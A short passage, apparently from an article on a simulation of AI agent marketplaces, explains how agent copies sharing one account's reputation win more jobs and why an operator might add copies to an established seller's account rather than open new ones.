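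All the copies behind a single account share its reputation, which the simulation suggests could be very profitable. When Chiu and colleagues let each agent take on more jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the work, especially if the jobs were all of one type. In the earlier example, an operator would need about eleven newcomers to match the $620 a month of one established seller. If that seller can attract more clients, the operator may earn more by adding copies to that seller's account than by opening new ones.
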